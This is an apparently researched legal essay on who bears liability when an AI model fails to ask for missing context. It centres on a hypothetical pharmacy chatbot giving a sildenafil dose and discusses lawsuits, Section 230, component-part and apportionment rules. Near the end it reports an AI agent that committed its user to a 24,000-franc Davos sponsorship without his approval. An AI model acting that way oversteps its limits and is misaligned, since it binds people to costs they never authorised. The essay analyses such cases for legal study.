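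Winters's complaint seems to take some of its language from suits like these. For example, it argues that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, which has little relevance to a blood clot.

A federal judge has also ruled against OpenAI, on a narrower point. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and his estate sued. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not proceed because a case over the same deaths was already in state court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit on that ground (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He also refused to pause it, because the state case wouldn't resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role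 won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

### When the user hurts somebody else

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, and other suits followed. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that Florida authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

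In one motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another motion, to dismiss three suits, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A judge may reject these arguments.

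Joshi's suit alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots", which is in a sense a complaint about missing context, in this case the gunman's purpose. Brown (2026) argues in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. Asking the gunman why he wanted to know would probably have achieved little, because a person planning a murder has a strong reason to lie.

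Winters's case also raises a different duty question from the shooting suits. US courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime against a stranger. They usually look for a special relationship between the defendant and the criminal or victim, or for a risk that the defendant created. Winters used ChatGPT himself and says he relied on its advice. If OpenAI defeats the shooting suits because it owed no duty to strangers, that ruling would have little bearing on its duty to users. If it loses, it will have a harder time denying that it owes users a duty of care.

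The argument that ChatGPT is not a product applies equally to both kinds of case, but it wouldn't defeat a negligence claim. In October 2023, a California judge hearing suits against social media companies held that their platforms were not products but let negligence claims against the companies proceed.

A court can also act before it decides who is liable. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and to give his chat logs to the woman suing the company (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Early access to logs would matter to anyone who claims that a system failed to ask a question, because the logs record what the system asked.

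### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from liability for content that other people provide. If a user posts false medical advice on a social network, the network is usually not liable. A chatbot's reply is harder to classify. The model writes it, which suggests that the company provided the content, but the company could argue that the model only passed on information from other people's writing. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* doesn't address Section 230. The Chabba family's lawyers argue that Section 230 does not protect OpenAI, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*.

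This defence is hard to apply to a failure to ask a question. The pharmacy chain's failure to ask about nitrates was its own, even if the words "50 mg" came from somebody else's drug label. Companies sometimes win under Section 230 by showing that a claim would force them to monitor or remove what others have posted, but the man's claim would only require the application to add a question of its own.

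Plaintiffs suing social media companies have similarly distinguished content from design. In 2023, the California judge ruled that Section 230 did not bar the negligence claims. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that in March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm from a young woman's social media addiction, after her lawyers based the case on the platforms' design. The distinction could help the man less, since he has to rely on what the application told him to explain how he was hurt.

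### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits a court's power to impose liability for speech. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that it barred all the claims because the characters' messages were speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for young men whom Oklahoma banned from buying beer.

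But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining how it expressed ideas in the way those do. She also cited an opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Conway left the issue open for later in the case, but the parties settled before she decided it.

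Free speech advocates criticize this part of the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI, a Washington think tank, warns that a final ruling that chatbot output isn't speech would deter companies from developing chatbots. In the Florida State University litigation, Joshi has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

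FIRE and AEI may well be right that a chatbot's words are speech, since users read them for ideas and information. That wouldn't necessarily defeat the man's claim, because patients can sue over a doctor's careless advice even though it is also speech. The comparison to a doctor is weaker when a chatbot gives general information, such as how sildenafil works.

A company could also object that a duty to ask would force it to speak. The objection would be serious if a statute dictated the exact wording of a question for every conversation about medicines. But negligence law would let the company choose whether to ask about nitrates, give a clear warning instead, or decline to name a dose.

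## Which company controls whether the question is asked?

In the sildenafil case, either the model provider or the pharmacy chain could have made the application ask about nitrates. The provider could have done this through training, and the chain through its system prompt, its screens and the information it passes to the model. Each company can also undo the other's precautions, sometimes without noticing.

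### What decides whether a system asks

Whether a model asks for missing context depends mainly on its training. Some providers now write down the behaviour they want and train the model towards it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and its Claude model uses these principles to critique and revise its own answers during training (Fortune, 2026). The pharmacy chain has no part in this training, and it can retrain a rented model only if the provider sells that service.

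OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", which is close to Learned Hand's test for a precaution. Before asking, they should look for the missing fact in the conversation or in trusted sources. They should normally attempt an answer and say what else would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. They should also avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". A question about nitrates is neither unnecessary nor trivial, but the model has to recognise that.

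The document's examples give less guidance on hidden dangers. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and the approved reply asks for the name of the medicine, but there the missing information is obvious. In another, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved reply mentions "certain medications" as a possible cause and suggests when to see a doctor, without asking what the user takes. That is reasonable for general information, but a model that answered a question about dose the same way would miss the nitroglycerin.

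OpenAI ranks instructions to its models at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The advice about clarifying questions is only a guideline, so context alone can override it. In one example, a developer tells the model to translate some code and output nothing else, and the approved reply doesn't ask where the code will run. A pharmacy chain that tells its application to reply only with a short answer might therefore stop it from asking about nitrates, even if the chain never mentions questions.

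The rule on medical advice ranks higher. Models should inform users "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". This is a developer-level default, so the chain can override it with an explicit instruction but the man can't. If the chain tells the application to give doses, it has deliberately removed one of the provider's safeguards.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates in the *Model Release Notes* list no change to the advice on clarifying questions.

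Anthropic divides control in a similar way. Companies that build on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can adjust Claude's defaults and restrict what it does, within Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic may also give Claude extra guidelines on particular subjects, including medical advice, partly to correct it where it is too cautious. *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists models' limited knowledge of "the context in which they're being deployed" among the causes of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour. The pharmacy chain knows that context much better than Anthropic does.

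The chain also decides what the model receives. Developers who use OpenAI's models can send them any sequence of messages, so the chain chooses whether to include the man's pharmacy record, his answers to an intake form, or what he typed last month. The chain could also ask about nitrates without relying on the model, by showing a form with a fixed question before the application discusses sildenafil.

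Memory can fail without the user knowing. When a ChatGPT conversation gets too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it and keeps the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts are still available to the model. A man who mentioned his nitroglycerin weeks ago might reasonably think he doesn't need to mention it again.

A deployer can also cap replies so tightly that the model can state a dose but has no room to ask a question. If the application closes after one reply, the user can't answer a question even if the model asks one.

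The table assumes that the chain rents a model that runs on the provider's computers.

| What affects asking | Who can change it | Who can see it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Provider in its tests, chain in its transcripts |
| Provider's behaviour rules | Provider, though the chain can override many of them | Provider in its tests, chain in its transcripts |
| System prompt | Chain | Chain |
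| Intake forms and records | Chain | Chain |
| Conversation memory | Chain, within the model's capacity | Chain, but often not the user |
| Length and number of turns | Chain, within the provider's limits | Chain |

### What each company can't see

Providers test whether their models follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of OpenAI's test prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. But the test covers simple everyday situations and has 596 prompts for 225 separate points, fewer than three each on average, so a model could score well without ever asking about nitrates.

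A provider can also monitor a model after release. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Such monitoring would probably not flag a reply of "50 mg".

The chain can search its transcripts for every conversation in which the application named a dose without asking, but it may not be able to find out why the application didn't ask. OpenAI says it may add its own system messages, which developers may not know about, and that developers may not receive the model's hidden reasoning. The transcript would look the same whether the model considered nitrates and decided not to ask or never considered them.

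The provider can change the model's behaviour after the chain has finished testing. In May 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and for developers, so that it gave fewer overly long replies. In January 2026 the company had also unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on one ChatGPT setting, which it fixed on February 4. OpenAI doesn't report whether either change affected clarifying questions, so a careful chain would have to repeat its nitrate test after each update.

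The model also lacks information, because it can't detect whether a developer using OpenAI's API has connected it to a separate user. Its output may go to a patient who could answer a question or to a program that can't.

### Making a system ask

Training can make a model ask more often. In *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They had another model write 100,000 health questions, some of them deliberately incomplete. Each model in training answered the questions, checked its answers for omissions, such as not asking about current medicines, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers.

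Scores rose by 18 to 26 percentage points on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI built with doctors. Gains were particularly large on the part that measures awareness of context. Some of the overall improvement probably came from an earlier round of training on a stronger model's answers. HealthBench grades a single reply, so it can reward a good question but can't show whether a patient would answer it.

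A provider could use this method before releasing a model, and a deployer could use it after downloading one. The researchers were from Tsinghua University and Huawei, and two of their three models were from Alibaba's Qwen series. Zhao and colleagues also succeeded in training a small model to ask for missing details.

A deployer that can't retrain the model can write a better prompt. *First Ask Then Answer* (Fu and Du, 2025) adds a paragraph to the user's request telling the model to think like an expert, ask for any missing key information, and answer straight away if nothing is missing. The model puts all its questions in one message. On the paper's combined measures, this did about 40% better than a basic prompt.

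The pharmacy chain would have to adapt that prompt. It typically leads the model to ask about five to seven aspects of a problem, and the man might give up before he reached the question about nitrates. It also forbids requests for "sensitive data". A cautious model could take that to include medicines, although the model in the paper's diabetes example did collect information about them. Given the MediQ result, the chain should also test the final advice.

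A third method leaves the model unchanged and puts a separate questioning program in front of it. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) presents one that looks up possible answers in a database of medical relationships and asks whichever question best separates them. It repeats this until it has enough information or has to give up. The model then receives the original query with the patient's answers.

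The researchers tried the program with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The first test used 1,034 synthetic patients and hid about half of each patient's symptoms. The models' first choice was the exact diagnosis 58% to 71% of the time with the program and 1% to 11% without it. That comparison makes the program look better than it is, because always guessing viral sinusitis would have scored 29%. When the models only had to name the right broad category, they scored 89% to 91% with the program and 75% to 84% without it.

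The second test is closer to the man's situation, because one undisclosed health condition could decide whether a food was safe. Of its 487 food queries, 186 involved unsafe foods. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 of the unsafe foods without the program and 6 with it. Wrong approvals fell from 22 to 14 for GPT-5.5 and stayed the same for two other models. But they rose from 5 to 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it also rejected fewer safe foods.

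Simulated patients answered the program's questions from complete hidden records, so they never forgot or lied. Even then, the same precaution made one provider's model much safer and another's less safe on the most important measure here. A chain that installs a program like this would need to test it with its provider's model and retest it whenever the provider replaced that model.

Providers are also starting to sell products designed for health care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists healthcare configurations that OpenAI offered developers in November 2026, some of which can search an index of medical evidence. Searching that index could turn up the warning about nitrates but not whether this man takes them.

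### The sildenafil question in four arrangements

If the man asks ChatGPT, OpenAI controls nearly everything. It trains the model, writes the rules, manages the memory and designs the screen. It doesn't have his medical records unless he has connected them. Outsiders can also build customised versions of ChatGPT, in which case they may have written some of the instructions. Otherwise, if ChatGPT doesn't ask about nitrates, OpenAI has no separate deployer to blame. Its job is harder than the pharmacy chain's, because people ask ChatGPT every kind of question and OpenAI can't prepare as thoroughly for each one.

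When the chain rents the model, as in the original example, both companies have some control. The chain knows that people will ask about medicines, and its pharmacists know about nitrates. Suppose it instructs the model to ask whether a customer takes nitrates before giving any dose of sildenafil, and the model asks in 97 of 100 test conversations. Only the provider can retrain the model to follow the instruction more reliably. But the chain knows from the test that the model sometimes doesn't ask, and it could put the question on a fixed screen instead. If the chain had told the model never to ask questions, the provider's training might have made no difference.

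In a third arrangement, the chain downloads a model and trains it further on its old customer-service chats. If most of those chats contain short, direct answers, the model may stop asking for missing context, even though the provider trained it to ask. The provider can't see this happen or correct the chain's copy. The chain controls this further training as well as the prompt and the records, and it could use the method that Zhou and colleagues tested. It may still know little about how the original model learned to behave.

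Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model may not have enough access or information to identify the risks they create, and that the original developer is unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification. They are mainly concerned with much larger dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they leave out companies that use a model as it is. But the same gap in knowledge exists with nitrates, though it is smaller when the chain only writes a prompt, since the provider still runs the model and can test it.

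Finally, a doctor might type the question about dose into the tool, and could then ask the man about nitrates directly. The hospital decides which records the tool can read, and the company that built the tool decides whether it points out missing facts. The model provider has the least influence over whether anyone asks the patient, though it could still train the model to remind the doctor.

### Who could prevent the injury most cheaply?

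The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society doesn't pay for a more expensive one. The man isn't the best party to bear the cost, even though he could easily have read the leaflet, because he didn't know there was a danger to look up.

If either company could prevent the injury alone, which one could do it for less depends on how many deployers use the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployer would spend $2,000 to write and test a question about nitrates, and the provider would spend $100,000 to train the model to ask it everywhere. The chain can prevent the injury for less if there is only one pharmacy application, but the provider can if there are more than 50. In either case, only the chain can check its own pharmacy file, because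 the provider has no access to it.

Often neither company can prevent the injury alone. The chain can ask the question, but the model has to use the answer, and the Gemini result suggests that it can fail to do so. Suppose the provider would have to spend $20,000 on its part of the fix and the chain $5,000 on the other part. The two parts together would prevent $100,000 of losses, but either would be useless without the other.

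If the chain bore the whole loss, as Calabresi's rule might seem to require because the chain's part is cheaper, the provider would have no reason to spend its $20,000 unless the chain paid it to. That deal would be worth making at a total cost of $25,000, but a small deployer that has to accept a provider's standard terms may be unable to make it. If the provider bore the whole loss instead, it would have to get every deployer to add the question and then check that they had.

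Dividing the loss can give both companies a reason to act. If each expects the other to do its part, the provider will spend $20,000 as long as it bears more than 20% of the loss, and the chain will spend $5,000 as long as it bears more than 5%. Any share for the provider between 20% and 95% would therefore work. Within that range, the economic argument gives no reason to prefer, say, 30% to 70%, so courts have to choose on other grounds, including legal tests based on control.

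Even a well-chosen division of liability can fail if each company expects the other to do nothing. Neither will then spend anything, because acting alone prevents no injuries. To avoid this, the chain would need some way to know that the provider's model uses the answers properly, and the provider would need to know that its deployers ask the questions.

Both companies also have to know there is a problem. Under the invented sildenafil figures used earlier, about one in 5,000 men who ask about the dose would be harmed if nobody asked whether they take nitrates. If a chain had 10,000 such users a year, about two would be injured, and the chain might not hear about either. The provider's other customers might have had dozens of injuries among their users, but the provider won't know unless somebody tells it.

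Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some downstream developers to report risks and incidents. A company shouldn't have to wait until someone is injured to report that its application failed to ask for missing context. The chain could search its transcripts for each time the application gave a dose of sildenafil without asking about nitrates, and send the provider the count.

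## How does case law divide a loss between provider and deployer?

No court seems to have divided a loss between a model provider and a separate deployer yet, so lawyers reason from older cases about suppliers of parts and raw materials. A court first has to decide whether the provider is liable at all to the man taking nitroglycerin. If the provider isn't liable, the pharmacy chain is the only one of the two companies he can recover from.

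### A bad part, or a good part badly fitted

The provider's first defence would be the *component parts rule*, which limits when the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product. Under Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the maker is liable if the part itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

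If a small electric motor overheats in normal use and starts a fire, the company that made it is liable whether the motor was in a fan or a toy. If the motor is sound but a toy maker fits it without a guard and a child gets hurt, the toy maker is liable. The motor company isn't liable unless it substantially participated in designing the toy. A company whose motors go into hundreds of products can't become an expert on each of them. According to the Restatement's comments, technical advice about a part doesn't by itself count as substantial participation, but designing a part specially for the buyer's product can.

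A model that rarely asks for missing context could be a defective part or a sound one. The provider would say that most users want a direct answer and that the model asks when a deployer tells it to, which the chain never did. The man would say that a safer design was feasible, since Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained models to ask more. The provider could reply that Zhao's model also asked unnecessary questions, so a change that protects a pharmacy's customers might make the model worse for everyone else.

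A court could settle much of this by having an expert test the model as a competent deployer would have used it. The expert could add a clear instruction to ask about nitrates before giving any dose, then run the man's conversation a hundred times. If the model now asks nearly every time, it was probably sound and the chain deployed it badly. If the model often fails to ask, or still replies "50 mg" after being told "nitroglycerin", the model looks defective.

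This test is less useful when two parts that work on their own fail together. For example, the questioning program that Abbasian and colleagues tested made Claude's food advice safer but Gemini's less safe. If a deployer had combined that program with Gemini, the defect would arguably lie in the combination, and Google would have a good defence unless it had helped to integrate the two.

The rule also assumes that the maker loses control of the part after selling it. A provider that runs the model on its own computers generates every reply and can still change the model, so it has a weaker claim to protection than the motor company. The rule fits better when a chain downloads and retrains the model, the third of the four arrangements described earlier.

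A provider that only sells access to a model and publishes documentation probably doesn't meet the test of substantial participation, but it probably does if its engineers write the chain's system prompt or tune the model on the chain's customer chats. This gives providers a reason to stay out of their customers' designs, even when their help would make an application safer.

### Why Google stayed in the Garcia case

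Judge Conway applied the component parts rule to Google in *Garcia*, the Florida suit over Character.AI. Google argued that it hadn't designed or run the app. But the plaintiff alleged that the app's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, and that Google had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker that substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

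The judge also allowed Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. To bring that claim, Garcia had to allege that Google knew about Character Technologies' wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. She relied on Google's earlier knowledge of the technology's dangers and on the cloud computing services Google supplied.

The component ruling is less threatening to an ordinary model provider than it might seem, because most providers have no shared history with their deployers and sell them access on standard terms. The man would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective, and the ruling gives little guidance on when a model that doesn't ask for missing context is defective. Garcia also never had to prove her allegations, because the case settled.

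The aiding claim could matter more. If the chain sent its provider a count of the conversations in which the application gave a dose without asking, as suggested earlier, the provider would know about the danger and would find it harder to defend continuing to supply the model without doing anything. But that knowledge might not be enough, because the provider would also have to know that the chain was breaching a duty to its users.

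### Relying on the deployer to warn

A provider could also argue that it warned the chain and relied on it to warn its customers. Under the *sophisticated-buyer rule*, a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by relying on a buyer that understands the danger. The closely related *bulk-supplier rule* covers materials such as chemicals delivered by tanker, where the supplier has no package to label and often cannot find the eventual users. Unlike the learned intermediary rule, neither rule requires anyone to know the individual user.

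*Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) shows the limits of this defence. Special Electric supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which used it to make pipe. William Webb handled the pipe at work and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The California Supreme Court held that, to use the defence, a supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the users. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and how feasible it is to warn users directly.

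Special Electric lost on both points. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos in general, but the evidence didn't show that it knew about the particularly acute risks of crocidolite, the type in question. One of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types, when the opposite was true. Special Electric also had no good evidence that it had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

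A pharmacy chain is similarly an expert on drugs but not on the model. Its pharmacists know that nitrates are dangerous with sildenafil, but the chain may not know how often the model gives a sildenafil dose without asking about nitrates. It wouldn't learn this from a notice that the model "can make mistakes". A useful warning would state that the model doesn't reliably ask about other medicines, and preferably how often it failed to ask in testing.

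Even with that warning, the provider's reliance on the chain would have to be reasonable, and the gravity of a heart attack weighs against it. A provider also has a better way of reaching users than an asbestos supplier did, because its model writes the reply and the provider can train it to include a warning or a question. The bulk-supplier rule therefore fits poorly when a company's product communicates with the user. The provider's strongest argument is that the chain knows which subjects its application covers and could easily add a precise question. If the provider had warned the chain specifically and the chain had promised to add the question, relying on that promise would probably be reasonable until the provider learned that the chain had broken it.

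### The English position

English courts haven't settled the division either, but in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by leading judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement on how existing law would probably apply to AI harms. The statement doesn't bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that it contains a warning against relying on it in "any particular circumstances". But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

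The taskforce expects contracts to divide most losses between companies, but the man has no contract with the provider, so he would have to rely on negligence. In negligence, developers are more exposed to liability for a narrow tool than for a general one. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

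That doesn't give foundation model developers general immunity. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that they may owe a duty where a foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. Health questions are so common that a provider could hardly claim a question about a medicine was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly claim it didn't foresee a pharmacy chain offering doses without screening anyone.

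If the man sued over a false or misleading statement, the pharmacy chain would be a more natural defendant than the model's developer. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to count as making statements to a chatbot's users. A court would probably attribute the words to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, so "50 mg" under the pharmacy's name would be the pharmacy's statement.

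The taskforce also thinks developers who issue updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. It cites *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that software developers owed duties to cryptocurrency owners, partly because the developers actively updated the code. A&O Shearman calls this position somewhat surprising and says it could discourage safety updates. But the firm thinks the risk of leaving a known danger in place will probably matter more to developers, since they might owe a duty anyway and breach it by doing nothing. The taskforce's point is mainly about application developers but extends to others in the supply chain, so it could well apply to a model provider that regularly changes how its model handles medical questions.

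A company can also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" that someone else misused. In *Begum v. Maran* (2021), a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi breaking yard. The Court of Appeal held it at least arguable that the broker owed a duty of care. The taskforce considers such liability "not impossible" for AI developers but likely to be rare, and thinks that the more general the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. It compares a general-purpose developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused AI model could do far more damage than a misused knife.

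The man didn't misuse anything, so the knife comparison barely applies to his case. The shipbroker is a closer comparison for a provider that keeps supplying a particular deployer despite knowing that the deployer's application is dangerous.

The taskforce is more willing to expect liability when an AI system acts autonomously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that "a developer and/or deployer" would very probably be liable unless harm of that kind was unforeseeable. The "and/or" leaves open how the two would share the loss.

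An NHS trust owes its patients a *non-delegable duty*, which means it remains responsible for work it hires someone else to do. If an outside developer's diagnostic tool is faulty, the trust can be liable to an injured patient even if it took all reasonable steps. The patient can therefore recover without working out which organisation was at fault, and the trust can then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The man would have a harder time showing that the chain owed him this duty, because a hospital takes charge of a patient's care, while the chain only answered his question.

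### Letting a jury infer carelessness

The man may not be able to find out what either company did wrong. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan proposes a way around this problem. He thinks negligence should be the main basis of liability for foundation models because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and takes more account of a risky activity's public benefits. Strict product liability also has gaps, such as models that developers release openly or use only internally.

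The usual objection to negligence is that an outsider can't prove a developer's carelessness. To address this, Ramakrishnan would borrow the *malfunction doctrine* from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary drive, the driver may not have to identify the faulty part, because a jury can infer a defect from the failure. Under the proposal, a victim could take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated "legitimate expectations of safe performance".

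Giving a dose without asking about nitrates isn't much like a crime. It might violate legitimate expectations of an application with a pharmacy's name on it, but less clearly those of the underlying model. The inference also works less well with two defendants. The driver in the brake case has to show that other causes are unlikely, and here the chain's system prompt is an obvious alternative. The doctrine would therefore help most against a company that is both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

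Developers who expect to be sued have less reason to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks, because what they find may become evidence. For example, a provider that never measures how often its model asks about other medicines has no figure that a plaintiff could use against it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that no liability rule can adequately solve this problem, and partly for this reason also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

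### Reading fault from the interaction log

Another proposal, in Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), would divide fault according to how the user and the system interacted, matching different kinds of interaction to existing legal rules. When someone controls an AI system step by step, as they would a calculator, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. When a system drifts into pursuing an aim that no user gave it, the developer would be strictly liable for the design. Between these extremes are cases where the user and the system plan together.

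Sometimes the user sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it. One man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. The agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares such an agent with an independent contractor, so the user isn't automatically responsible for methods he didn't choose. The companies behind the agent may be liable for letting it make large commitments without his approval.

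When the system instead gives advice that a person carries out, as with the sildenafil, Yao would apply rules from professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. The developer bears more of the fault if the interface hides how uncertain the advice is, but users who ignore a clear warning bear some themselves. In the man's case, an honest statement of uncertainty would be "This answer doesn't take account of your other medicines."

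Yao also wants agents to get confirmation before any high-risk action. This is close to a duty to elicit, but the agent would be asking for the user's approval rather than for a missing fact. The man would have approved, since he wanted the dose and didn't know about the danger.

Yao's proposal is mainly about dividing fault between users and the companies behind an AI system. In the Davos case, Yao says that liability may fall on "the developer, tool provider, or deployer" but doesn't explain how those three would share it. The records Yao wants companies to keep would help, because a complete log would show whether the chain's instructions mentioned nitrates and whether the model followed them. That is most of what a court needs to tell a defective model from a badly deployed one. If the log is missing, Yao would let the court draw an inference against whichever company controlled it.

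### What the percentages are worth

Suppose the man survives with a loss of $1,000,000, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on him, 60% on the chain and 30% on the provider. Under *comparative fault*, the court deducts his share, which leaves $900,000. He gets the full $900,000 if both companies can pay.

But if the chain is insolvent, the liability rule determines whether the man or the provider bears the chain's 60% share. Under *several-only liability*, each company pays only its own share, so the man gets $300,000 from the provider. Under *joint and several liability*, he can collect the whole $900,000 from the provider. The provider can then claim $600,000 back from the chain, but that claim is worth little or nothing against an insolvent company.

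Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Others divide an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a California case in which two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the loss. If the victim is included in this division too, he and the provider share the loss in the ratio 10 to 30, so he bears 25% and collects $750,000.

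| Rule | He collects if the chain is insolvent | He collects if the provider is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several at 51% fault or more | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion to fault | $750,000 | about $857,000 |
| Joint and several | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Under full joint and several liability, whether the provider is liable at all can matter much more than its percentage. If the jury had given the provider 1% and the chain 89%, and the chain were insolvent, the provider would still owe $900,000. Providers would then have a strong reason to fight over the component parts rule and to check that their deployers carry insurance.

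The man's 10% share of the fault can matter just as much. A few states still follow *contributory negligence*, a rule that generally gives nothing to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

### Do these rules change whom jurors blame?

If jurors know that a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay everything, they might invent that 1% to make sure the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 199 US adults recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person judged two of four hypothetical cases in which somebody lost $100,000.

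Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that deployed it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and had them divide the fault again among the other three. Before a third round, about two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability or contributory negligence. The rest learned only rules under which payments change gradually. An on-screen calculator showed all participants how much each party would owe.

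In the first round, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, its share often went to somebody other than the company. Three participants had started with the same division, and they responded differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
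| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) moved at least part of the system's share to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who only scaled up the remaining shares, as the second participant did. A smaller group, 27%, gave the victim or the user more than scaling up would explain, as the third participant did. If the company should answer for everything its system does, the 73% figure is more worrying, because even scaling up the remaining shares cost the victim money. Otherwise, the 27% figure is more worrying.

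Learning a threshold rule made little difference. Among people who had learned the rule, 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who hadn't. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself. Together they made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

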